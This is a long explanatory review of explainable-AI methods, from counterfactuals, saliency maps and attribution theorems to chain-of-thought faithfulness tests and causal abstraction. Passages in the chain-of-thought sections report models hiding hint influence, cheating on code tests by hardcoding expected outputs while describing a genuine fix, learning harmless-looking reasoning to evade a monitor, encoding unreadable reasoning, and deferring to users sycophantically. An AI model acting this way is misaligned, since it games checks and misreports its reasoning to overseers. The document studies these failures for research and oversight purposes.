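Counterfactual explanations suit this applicant better. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed them to help people understand and contest decisions and change future ones. The bank searches for a small change to the file that would reverse the decision, then reports it: "If your income had been £4,000 higher, we would have approved the loan." Bank A would tell our applicant that clearing the late payment is enough, while Bank B would say she has to fix both problems. Either bank can check its statement by running the model on the altered file.

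There are usually several such changes, though, and the bank picks which to report. In the scorecard example, at least four would have got the applicant approved. She may also be unable to make one change without affecting something else the bank considers. If she moves to a better-paid job to raise her income, her years in the job go back to zero.

Counterfactuals also reveal little about the rest of the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced the decision. They prove that counterfactuals are not informative if the model could be any smooth function, and that SHAP explanations are not informative if it could be any decision tree. Explanations become informative only when people already know that the model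 is of a simpler kind. This result matters to a regulator who wants to infer a bank's general policy from individual explanations, but not to an applicant who only wants to know the effect of one change.

### Saliency maps and random networks

Saliency maps apply the idea of ranking inputs to the pixels of an image. The simplest kind uses the gradient, ∂S/∂x, which is how fast the score S for a class (such as "bird") changes as a pixel x changes. Gradients can mislead when a network is already certain, because then no small change matters much, even to the pixels that made it certain. Integrated Gradients deals with this by starting from a blank image x̄ and adding up the gradients on the way to the real one:

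(x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

Other variants include SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals while tracing the score back through the network. The maps often look convincing, with the bird's outline bright against a dark background.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether the maps depend on the network at all. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, until nothing it had learned was left. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks could memorise the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. If a map describes what a network has learned, both treatments should change it a lot.

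Plain gradients and GradCAM, which works with the network's last image-processing layer, passed the randomisation test. Guided backpropagation, alone or combined with GradCAM, failed because its maps hardly changed however much of the network the researchers randomised. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The positive and negative signs in its maps became unrelated to the original ones almost at once, but a viewer could still make out the bird after several blocks of layers were randomised. Adebayo and colleagues compare the failing methods to an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using any network. Because objects have outlines, such a tracing will usually seem to highlight the right thing.

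*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the test has its own weakness, because its results depend on the task. In the paper's experiments, each picture contained several objects and different networks learned to name different ones, so a good map had to highlight the object its network named. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. In an ordinary photograph with only one object, a trained network and a random one may both respond most to that object, so similar maps are weaker evidence against the method.

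Developers now routinely use randomisation as a check, as *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) does for a new image classifier. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that feature attribution and several newer methods can still produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters. Its title refers to a study in which standard statistical analysis of brain scans showed apparent signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against specific alternatives. Even a method that passes the randomisation check may be wrong, because a map can change whenever the network changes and still highlight the wrong pixels.

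### When the methods disagree

If several methods measured the same thing well, their lists of important inputs would mostly match. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 said they had often seen the methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One of them had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

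The researchers then compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient methods on criminal records, loan applications, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on seven facts about each defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the facts in roughly opposite orders. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when the inputs were large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means identical order and 0 means no relation). But the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad on single pixels was 0.001.

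Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the answers, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or admitted they didn't know.

Two methods can disagree and both be right. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while SHAP describes a difference from the average. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreements to interactions between inputs, as with our two banks, and to dependence between inputs, as with income and postcode. It looks for regions of the data where the explanations agree. Finding them would help somebody choose between lists, but *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) cautions that methods that agree closely can all be wrong.

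Attributions also depend on the type of model. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, studied 24 datasets and found that models with the same predictions can get substantially different attributions. Attributions tended to agree between models of the same type, such as two tree-based models, but not between tree-based and linear models. So a bank that switches to a different type of model might make the same decisions but give different reasons for them. The new reasons could be accurate, since two models can reach the same outputs by different calculations. A list of factors therefore describes the bank's model and shouldn't be read as a fact about creditworthiness.

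Deliberate deception is possible too, because a developer can build a biased model in such a way that these methods report harmless factors.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether attributions let people predict what happens when an input changes. Their theorems cover methods with two properties. The first, which they call "completeness", is that the attributions add up to the output minus the average output. The second is that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, but LIME and plain gradients don't.

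Suppose a model scores applicants using only their income. The adding-up rule requires income's attribution to equal an applicant's score minus the average score. If both scores are 50, the attribution is zero, whether a small raise would increase her score sharply, lower it or leave it unchanged. She wants to know the effect of such a raise, but the attribution compares her with people whose incomes are far from hers.

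The general theorem extends this to many inputs. For any attribution value and any behaviour near the applicant, some model in the family has both. Suppose a rule uses the attribution to guess whether more income would raise her score. If the rule is right at least 80% of the time for every model where more income would raise it, then it is right at most 20% of the time for some model where more income wouldn't. Random guessing gives the same trade-off.

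The proof assumes that the average includes some people outside the applicant's neighbourhood, which is nearly always true. It also assumes that the family of models is flexible enough to behave in any way near her and still vary freely elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this, but linear models do not. The result is also a worst-case one. It rules out a guarantee that holds for every model in the family, but attributions may still work well on the models people actually train.

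Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular datasets, including one of credit applications, and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each, raised and lowered the inputs, and checked whether the attributions predicted the direction and rough size of the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and the gradient methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

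Later results on the size of inputs' effects are less discouraging. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME rankings with how strongly models responded to changes in their inputs. On California house prices, the rank correlations were 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME. On wine quality, both were about 0.3. Random rankings would score about zero, so both methods partly captured the models' behavior, though only weakly on the wine data.

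The direction of a feature's effect seems to be harder to identify than its size. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to 116 features inside a language model, which the researchers could turn up or down to see the effect. SHAP's values had a correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effects, but the researchers could not distinguish the values' correlation with direction from zero. The plain weights of a linear classifier had a correlation of 0.41 with direction.

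People act on these numbers. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. Bilodeau and colleagues advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. This can take many runs, about 20,000 in their example of reliably checking whether a model is sensitive to a ten-pixel watermark. But a bank can find out whether clearing one late payment would help an applicant just by running her file again without it.

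Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, defends explanations that are incomplete and even somewhat unfaithful to the computation. People explain their decisions through beliefs and desires, without describing their neurons. He thinks a similar explanation can often be enough to judge whether a machine's decision is justified, if it tracks the system's behaviour. This seems a fair reply to anyone who demands an account of every parameter. But the list from our two banks doesn't meet his condition, because it is the same for both banks even though they behave differently.

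### Horses, watermarks and wolves

Attribution methods have nonetheless revealed serious faults that accuracy tests missed. In the best-known case, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) found that an image classifier that was good at recognising horses relied on a copyright watermark. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the training pictures came from the photo site Flickr and that the horse pictures very often carried one. The test pictures came from the same collection, so relying on the watermark worked there too. A heat map over a single picture could be enough to expose the problem. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) found the same reliance in another network trained on pictures from this collection.

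LIME exposed a similar fault in a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christian and atheist ones with 94% accuracy. LIME highlighted words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheist group. When Ribeiro and colleagues tried the classifier on ordinary web pages about the two subjects, its accuracy fell to 57%. A version trained on cleaned-up posts reached 69% on the web pages, but anyone choosing by test accuracy would have rejected it because it scored 89% on the original test.

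They also deliberately trained a bad classifier, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, 10 trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The change is large, though some of it may be due to the same students taking a second look.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts in training images and tested whether explanations would reveal them to someone who did not know what to look for. The explanations were ineffective, especially for shortcuts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attributions also sometimes pointed to a shortcut that the model did not use. However, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*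 (2022) argues that some explanations may be able to detect unknown shortcuts.

This is why a finding is much stronger once an intervention has confirmed it. Lapuschkin and colleagues named their paper after Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof, and that satisfied a commission of experts. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts, the psychologist Pfungst then had the questions asked by someone who didn't know the answers, and Hans failed. He had been reading the questioner's posture. Closer observation might have suggested this, but Pfungst had to change the conditions to confirm it.

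The equivalent test for the horse classifier is to erase the watermark from pictures of horses and paste it onto pictures of other things. If the "horse" scores fall for the first set and rise for the second, the classifier uses the watermark, whatever a heat map shows. If the scores don't change, the heat map was wrong to highlight the watermark. The experimenter has to suspect the watermark first, and a heat map is an easy way to find it when the shortcut is a visible mark in one corner. If the shortcut is a blurred background, the map may highlight the animal instead, and nobody would have a reason to run the experiment.

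## Do a language model's stated reasons reflect how it reached its answer?

A language model can produce reasons by itself in ordinary sentences, often before it gives its answer, whereas a heat map or a list of factors requires running a separate method on the model.

Suppose the bank gives loan applications to a language model and asks it to work through each one step by step before deciding. The model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word. It computes each token from all the text so far, including the bank's instructions, the application and what it has already written. If it writes "the repayments would take 45% of her income", that sentence is an input to the calculation that produces the word "refuse". The chain of thought may therefore be part of how the model reached the decision, whereas a heat map never is.

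But the application is one of the inputs too. The model might compute the refusal directly from the application, in which case it would have written "refuse" after almost any paragraph. The reasoning would then be a justification for an answer that was already settled. The applicant can't tell from the text whether this happened.

The bank could also wait for the decision and then ask the model why it refused her. Even if this explanation matches the chain of thought word for word, it cannot have caused the refusal, because the refusal came first. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether a chain of thought affected the answer.

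### The hint test

Much of the evidence comes from the hint test, in which researchers plant a suggested answer in the prompt and check whether the reasoning mentions it. With invented numbers, it goes like this:

1. Give a model 1,000 multiple-choice questions and record its answers.
2. Ask the same questions again, each with a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", where C is an option the model did not choose the first time.
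3. Count the questions on which the model switched to the suggested option. Say there are 200.
4. Read the reasoning for those 200 and count the cases where it acknowledges the professor's influence. Say there are 50.

The acknowledgement rate is 50/200, or 25%. In the other 150 cases, the stated reasoning supports C but omits something that very probably changed the answer to C. Anyone who relied on the text would misunderstand what the answer depended on.

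This doesn't mean that 25% of the model's reasoning is faithful. The test gives no information about the 800 questions where the model didn't switch to the hinted answer, and the 50 texts that mention the professor could be wrong about everything else. Some switches may also be accidents, since a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. If 20 of the 200 would have happened without a hint, there was no influence to acknowledge in those cases, and the rate among the rest is 50/180, or 28%.

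The rate also doesn't measure how often hints change answers. Suppose a second model switches its answer on only 20 questions and never mentions the professor. Its acknowledgement rate is 0%, which sounds much worse, but the hint changed only 2% of its answers without being mentioned, compared with 15% for the first model.

### What hint tests have found

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they arranged the prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position and never mentioned the pattern in their explanations, as Barez, Wu and colleagues recount in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026). Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, and the models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

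Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, mention hints more often. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Chua and Evans in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time and DeepSeek-V3, which lacks that training, only 7%. But Chen and colleagues tested a larger set of hints in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) and found rates of about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

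*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. It used 498 questions, and every hint pointed to a wrong answer. Written hints moved a model to that answer in 10,276 cases, and the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size.

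Young had two automatic methods of deciding whether a text acknowledged a hint, and they often disagreed.

| What the hint claims | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and a panel of three models |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
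| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint shows why, because the phrase search accepts any text with words like "the professor believes", while Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. If a model writes "The professor says C, but I'll work it out myself" and then argues for C, the text could pass the phrase search even if Claude Sonnet 4 rejects it. This may be the most misleading case, because the text mentions the hint but presents the answer as independent of it.

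Young's main acknowledgement rate for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, nearly double what Chen and colleagues found. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since then, and his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. An acknowledgement rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which hints and judge were used.

How often hints change a model's answer also matters. In his data, Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 68% of its hints and Seed-1.6-Flash 40%, but hints changed Qwen's answers about twice as often. As a result, the two had similar rates of unacknowledged influence, with a hint changing the answer without the model acknowledging it in roughly one run in seven.

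The figures so far describe the reasoning, which many users never read. When Young searched for hint-related keywords, he found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. He thinks the models suppress the acknowledgement of the hint. Another possible explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, if the bank sends the applicant only the final answer, she gets much less information than the bank has.

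Most of these tests use hints that point to wrong answers. Young mentions a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that holds more widely, tests with wrong hints overstate how often a model's stated reasoning acknowledges outside influences that are helpful.

### Changing the reasoning instead of the question

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes tests that alter the prompt from tests that alter the chain of thought. Lanham and colleagues developed several of the second kind in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023).

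In one test, researchers cut the model's reasoning off early and made it answer immediately. For example, they might cut a four-step chain of thought after zero, one, two, three or all four steps. The table gives invented figures for how often the early answer matches the final one.

| Steps kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Model B | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | 100% |

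Model B's answer was nearly fixed before it wrote anything. Researchers summarize the percentages by plotting them as a curve and measuring the area above it, which is 0.30 for Model A and about 0.04 for Model B. A larger area suggests less after-the-fact reasoning.

*LIFT* (2025) gives a version that scores each step i:

score = log p(answer | question, all steps) − log p(answer | question, steps before i)

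If removing step 3 and everything after it lowers the probability of the answer from 0.9 to 0.3, the score for step 3 is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. A score near zero means the earlier steps had already determined the answer.

Lanham and colleagues also had a model rewrite one sentence of the reasoning to make it wrong, let the original model continue from there, and checked whether the answer changed. When the faulty reasoning led to a number that wasn't among the answer options, the model often picked the nearest option, which is hard to explain unless it was using what it had written.

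How much the reasoning mattered varied a lot from task to task. Barez and colleagues also cite the paper as evidence that larger models give less faithful explanations.

These tests can overstate or understate how much a model's answer depends on its written steps. An edited text may be so unlike anything the model would write that the model behaves erratically and changes its answer for that reason. Cutting the text short avoids some of this, since the remaining steps are the model's own. A model may also have several routes to the same answer, like the bank that refused anyone with either a late payment or a short job history. Deleting one step then changes nothing, even if the model used it.

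### The case against chain of thought as an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's answer unless somebody has checked it by other means. They set four conditions for a faithful one:

- **Causal relevance.** The individual steps matter. If someone can replace a step with its opposite and get the same answer, the step was irrelevant.
- **Causal dependence.** The answer depends on the reasoning, and not on some unstated motive.
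- **Completeness.** The reasoning discloses every factor that was critical to the answer.
- **Soundness.** The steps follow proper standards, such as those of logic or law.

The fourth condition, soundness, is odd because a faithful account has to include a model's bad reasons too. Barez and colleagues concede that soundness is not strictly required, but a few lines later they call all four conditions jointly necessary. It seems better to judge faithfulness by the first three conditions and treat soundness as a desirable property of the reasoning.

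A simplified explanation meets the paper's standard if it correctly describes the causes that mattered. It doesn't have to cover every internal calculation, so the standard is less extreme than the paper's title suggests.

They identify three ways chains of thought fail. Their running example is a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, which has a third side of 13 cm and a perimeter of 30 cm.

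| Failure | Example | How to detect it | What is left for the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-driven rationalisation | The prompt contains the false line "5 + 12 + 13 = 32", and the model presents 32 as its own result | Remove the line and see if the answer changes | A misleading account of the decision |
| Silent error correction | One step gives the third side as 16, and a later step uses 13 without comment | Read the steps for contradictions | A correct answer, with a written route that may not lead to it |
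| Latent shortcut | The model has memorised the result but writes out the whole calculation | Examine the model's internal computation | A partial account, useful if someone has validated it |

Arcuschin and colleagues documented the second and third failures in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). On problems from the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition, models sometimes made an illogical leap and still gave the correct solution. The researchers had not planted hints in these problems, so the finding counters the objection that unfaithful reasoning appears only when researchers try to induce it.

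Barez and colleagues then looked at how other researchers use chains of thought. They had GPT-4o sort the 1,000 most recent papers on the topic, dating from April 2024 to June 2025, by what they claimed. In 21.7% of the papers, a central claim relied on the chain of thought being a true account of the model's computation. That figure combines the 18.6% of papers that used it in a method, such as diagnosing errors by reading the reasoning, and the 3.1% that used it to argue that a system was safe. A further 15.2% showed the reasoning to people as an explanation, but their main results didn't depend on it.

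The share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers, but these are small samples. The overall figure also depends on a language model's reading of excerpts, though it would have to be much too high for the practice to be rare. The conclusions of the 217 papers need an assumption that often fails, but the count doesn't show that those conclusions are false.

### The reply: leaving something out is not lying

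In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) answered an earlier version of this argument. They think researchers have confused unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A model's computation runs along many paths in parallel, so any readable account has to leave things out. If the professor's opinion was one of several influences, reasoning that omits it but describes the others correctly is incomplete but not false.

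They first reproduced the usual result. With three small models and three kinds of hint, the reasoning did not mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer. They then applied other tests to the reasoning texts that had left the hint out.

One test replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots and leaves the hint in place. If the answer changes, the reasoning contributed to it. In many settings, over 20% of the chains of thought that had failed the hint test passed this one, and for one model and hint the figure was 60%. Another test alters the model's parameters until it has "unlearned" one step of the reasoning, then asks for the answer without any reasoning. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains of thought that the researchers could test this way contained a step whose unlearning changed the answer. Gemma-3-4b showed the opposite pattern,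 doing better on the dots test and worse on the unlearning test. These alternative tests therefore also give conflicting results, and Zaman and Srivastava conclude that no single measure captures faithfulness.

#### Asking many times

If reasoning omits a hint only because it is a compressed summary, the hint should turn up in some other summary of the same decision. Zaman and Srivastava therefore generated 128 responses to each hinted question. Call the number that switched to the hinted answer n, and the number of those that mentioned the hint c. The chance that at least one of k randomly chosen switched responses mentions the hint is

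faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

Gemma's average for the professor hint reached nearly 90% at k = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made almost no difference for hints in the metadata or black squares printed next to an option. Zaman and Srivastava infer that much of the failure to mention the professor is due to incompleteness. They suggest that models treat a human recommendation as worth mentioning, unlike a tag or a symbol.

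The 90% is less reassuring than it sounds. If 4 of 40 switched responses mention the professor, faithful@16 is 88%, but faithful@1 is only 10%. The applicant gets one response, and nine times out of ten it wouldn't mention the professor. Zaman and Srivastava anticipate the charge of cherry-picking and reply that if mentions were random, the curves for all the hints should rise in a similar way from different starting points. But if a model mentioned a hint once in a thousand responses, its curve would still be below 2% at k = 16 and would look flat. The curves show which hints models sometimes mention and which they almost never do, but they don't explain the difference.

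They also blame tight limits on the length of the reasoning. This fits poorly with Chen and colleagues' finding, as reported by Young, that reasoning was longer when it omitted the hint than when it mentioned it.

#### Following the hint through the text

The mediation analysis is the most interesting part of the reply. A hint can affect the answer directly, or it can affect the reasoning, which then affects the answer. To separate these effects, Zaman and Srivastava combined prompts and reasoning from different runs and measured the probability of the hinted answer. With invented numbers:

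| Prompt | Reasoning | Chance of the hinted answer |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | Written without the hint | 10% |
| Hint | Written without the hint | 30% |
| No hint | Written with the hint, but never mentions it | 50% |

The direct effect of the hint is 30 − 10 = 20 percentage points. The indirect effect, which passes through the reasoning, is 50 − 10 = 40 points. If the reasoning had no effect on the answer, the indirect effect would be zero.

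For the professor hint, it was clearly above zero in all three small models and on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was generally larger when the metadata gave away the answer, and the indirect effect was generally larger when the hint was a pattern of black squares. Qwen3-32B was an exception among the larger models, because the reasoning it wrote under the metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

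This is good evidence against the view that chains of thought only defend answers already settled, but weaker evidence that they are faithful. Suppose a loan officer wants to refuse an applicant because a colleague dislikes her. He writes a memo about her income that never mentions the colleague. The credit committee refuses her because of the memo, but she can't learn the officer's real reason from it.

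The reply also has a technical weakness. The language model used to detect mentions of the hint had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, so most of the mentions it reported were wrong and it missed most of the real ones. But when Zaman and Srivastava reran the dots and unlearning tests using only texts that contained none of the hint's words, their conclusions held.

In the current version of their paper, Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness but say that any notable amount of it is still dangerous. The two papers differ little in practice, since Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful and also want other tests used alongside the chain of thought.

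When a model's stated reasons differ from how it reached its answer, their usefulness depends on what the reader wants to know. An engineer looking for ideas about why a model fails can learn a lot from an incomplete account. But a bank that wants to show its model ignored an applicant's postcode would have to change the postcode and run the application again. It can't rely on the stated reasoning never mentioning the postcode, because models in these experiments repeatedly leave out factors that affected their answers.

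### Measuring faithfulness without a hint

A hint test can detect only the influences that somebody thought to plant. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, propose more general measures. Call the prompt P, the chain of thought C and the answer A. They want the information that determines the answer to flow from P through C to A, with no shortcut from P to A, and they break this into three properties:

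- **Sufficiency:** someone who reads only the reasoning can tell what the answer will be. In symbols, the uncertainty H(A | C) is low.
- **Completeness:** once someone has the reasoning, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer. In symbols, I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
- **Necessity:** changing the reasoning changes the answer.

A model's stated reasons can be sufficient for its answer without being necessary. If the model had already settled on an answer before writing a defence of it, the defence is sufficient because anyone can predict the answer from it, but it isn't necessary because the model didn't need it to reach the answer.

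To measure sufficiency, a second model reads the reasoning and predicts the answer. Its uncertainty is 2 bits if it gives four options 25% each, and about 0.24 bits if it gives one option 97% and the others 1% each. One method for measuring the other two properties blocks the answer from drawing on either the prompt or the reasoning and records how much the answer's probabilities change. Another uses gradients to compare how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the prompt and in the reasoning.

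Jia and colleagues checked these measures on two models. When a hint had changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time and a version of DeepSeek-R1 did so 54.3% of the time. The sufficiency measure and the gradient measures also ranked Qwen as more faithful. But one measure of necessity gave the opposite ranking, because blocking the reasoning changed Qwen's answers less than DeepSeek's. This may be because the hint was still in the prompt, so a model that openly follows hints could follow it again without its reasoning.

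The validation covered only two models, which is very few, and its standard of comparison was the hint test, whose meaning is disputed. The word "completeness" is also misleading, because the loan officer's memo has all three properties yet leaves out a factor that mattered. The committee's decision depends on the memo and can be predicted from it, and knowing about the colleague's dislike doesn't improve the prediction once one has read the memo. These measures can show that the model reached its answer through the text, but not whether the text discloses what shaped it.

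### Reasoning the model cannot do without

Emmons and colleagues argue in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that on a hard enough task, a model has to use its chain of thought as working memory, so it has less freedom to write something unrelated to what it is doing. Arithmetic is similar for people. Someone who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 can write any account of how she worked it out, but to multiply 4,738 by 9,261, most people need to write down the intermediate results, and if they wrote false ones they would usually get the wrong answer.

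Barez and colleagues treat this argument as a serious alternative to their own view, and agree that faithfulness may have to be judged task by task. The argument is most relevant to monitoring, where a person or a second model reads the reasoning to catch misbehaviour. A monitor needs the plan to appear somewhere in the text, not a full account of the computation, and some harmful actions take a lot of planning. The argument applies less to the professor hint, because copying an answer takes no working memory.

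It may also explain why larger models seemed less faithful in the 2023 tests. If a larger model can do more without writing anything down, it might not need written steps for a task that a small model could only do with them.

A model can depend on the text it writes before answering even when people cannot understand that text. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved more problems when they could first produce meaningless filler such as dots, apparently because the extra tokens gave them more computation. In other experiments, models trained on corrupted reasoning did about as well as those trained on correct reasoning. Young notes that Roger and Greenblatt got language models to encode their reasoning in text that people could not interpret.

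Training can also make a model's chain of thought less informative. Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that a monitor that read models' reasoning could catch them cheating on tasks. When the researchers rewarded models for reasoning that the monitor did not flag, the models learned to write harmless-looking text and kept cheating. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become less monitorable.

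### Training models to give better reasons

Rewards can make reasoning less faithful, and Jia and colleagues tested whether they can also make it more faithful, without rewarding any particular wording. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens all the calculations behind a right answer, including any shortcut from the prompt to the answer. Their most successful method, CoT Gradient, lets only the reasoning part of the text contribute directly to changes in the model's parameters.

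In one experiment, a small model learned arithmetic from problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model increasingly followed the guess and seldom mentioned it. All the modified training methods made the model mention the guess much more often.

In another experiment, models had to repair faulty code and earned rewards for passing visible tests. They learned to cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs, which passed nearly all the visible tests but only about a third of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, their reasoning described a genuine repair and almost never mentioned the table. Models given CoT Gradient training still cheated, but their reasoning often contained the table, so a person reading it could have caught them.

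Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward reasoning that helps a reader predict what the model would do in a different situation. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe faithful reasoning in much the same way, as consistency between a model's account of its behaviour and the behaviour itself. The method works roughly as follows:

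1. Run the model on a question with a hint and on the same question without it.
2. Show a second model, the simulator, the hinted question with the reasoning and answer, and have it predict the answer to the question without the hint.
3. If the simulator is wrong, have the first model rewrite its reasoning to state the hint's influence.
4. Train the model towards reasoning that led to correct predictions and away from reasoning that didn't.

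One test question asked whether it was wrong to eat a donut that one's husband was saving for breakfast, and the user added that they thought the answer was no. Before training, the model answered no and gave the reason that eating the donut was a minor matter. After training, it was just as deferential and again answered no, but it made the deference visible: it wrote that eating the donut was inconsiderate and that it would adjust its response to fit the user's opinion.

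On one set of logic questions, the simulator went from catching 12% of hint-influenced answers to catching 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Telling models to be faithful, or letting them reason at greater length, helped much less.

The gains were far smaller without planted hints. Hase and Potts also had a language model write related questions, for example by changing "most" to "least", and tested whether the reasoning helped the simulator predict the answers to those. The simulator's accuracy improved by about 2 percentage points. On two of the four datasets in the main experiment, the improvement came from the answers becoming more predictable, not from the reasoning being more informative.

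Even within the hint test, training helped much less with hints against an answer. Hase and Potts used a score that combines catching real influence with avoiding false alarms. Training raised it from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an option, but only from 53% to 57% for hints that an option was wrong, such as a fake programmer's comment marking it as incorrect. Training on planted hints also didn't carry over to the related questions, so a model that has learned to acknowledge a professor's opinion may be no more open about whatever else affects its answers.

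## Can examining a network's internal computation test the reasons it gives?

A neural network turns its input into an output through a long series of intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers with access to the network can record these numbers, change some of them while it runs, and see what happens to the output. This gives them a more direct way to test a stated reason than changing the prompt or editing the text.

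Suppose the bank's language model writes that it refused an applicant because the repayments would take 45% of her income. If that is how it decided, some of its activations should represent this share. A researcher would have to find those activations, replace only them with the values they take when the model processes the file of someone whose repayments would take 15%, and check whether the model now approves the loan. Changing the income on her application would be a different test, because the model might also use income in some other way, such as to estimate her age. If the stated reason is complete, doing the same replacement for factors the model didn't mention, such as her postcode, should not change the decision.

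Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it is a correct causal abstraction of the network's computation, meaning a simpler model whose parts correspond to parts of the network and have the same effects when changed.

### Swapping a partial sum

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. A person might add the first two and then add the third. To find out whether the network does this too, researchers guess that some location L inside it holds x + y. They run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record the activations at L. Then they run it on (1, 2, 3), but replace the new activations at L with the recorded ones, a swap called an interchange intervention. If L holds x + y, the network should now add 9 and 3 and output 12 instead of 6.

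One swap isn't enough, as the table shows for the input (1, 2, 3).

| What L holds | Output after a swap from (4, 5, 6) | Output after a swap from (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 13 |
| y + z | 12 | 16 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 19 |
| Something the output doesn't depend on | 6 | 6 |

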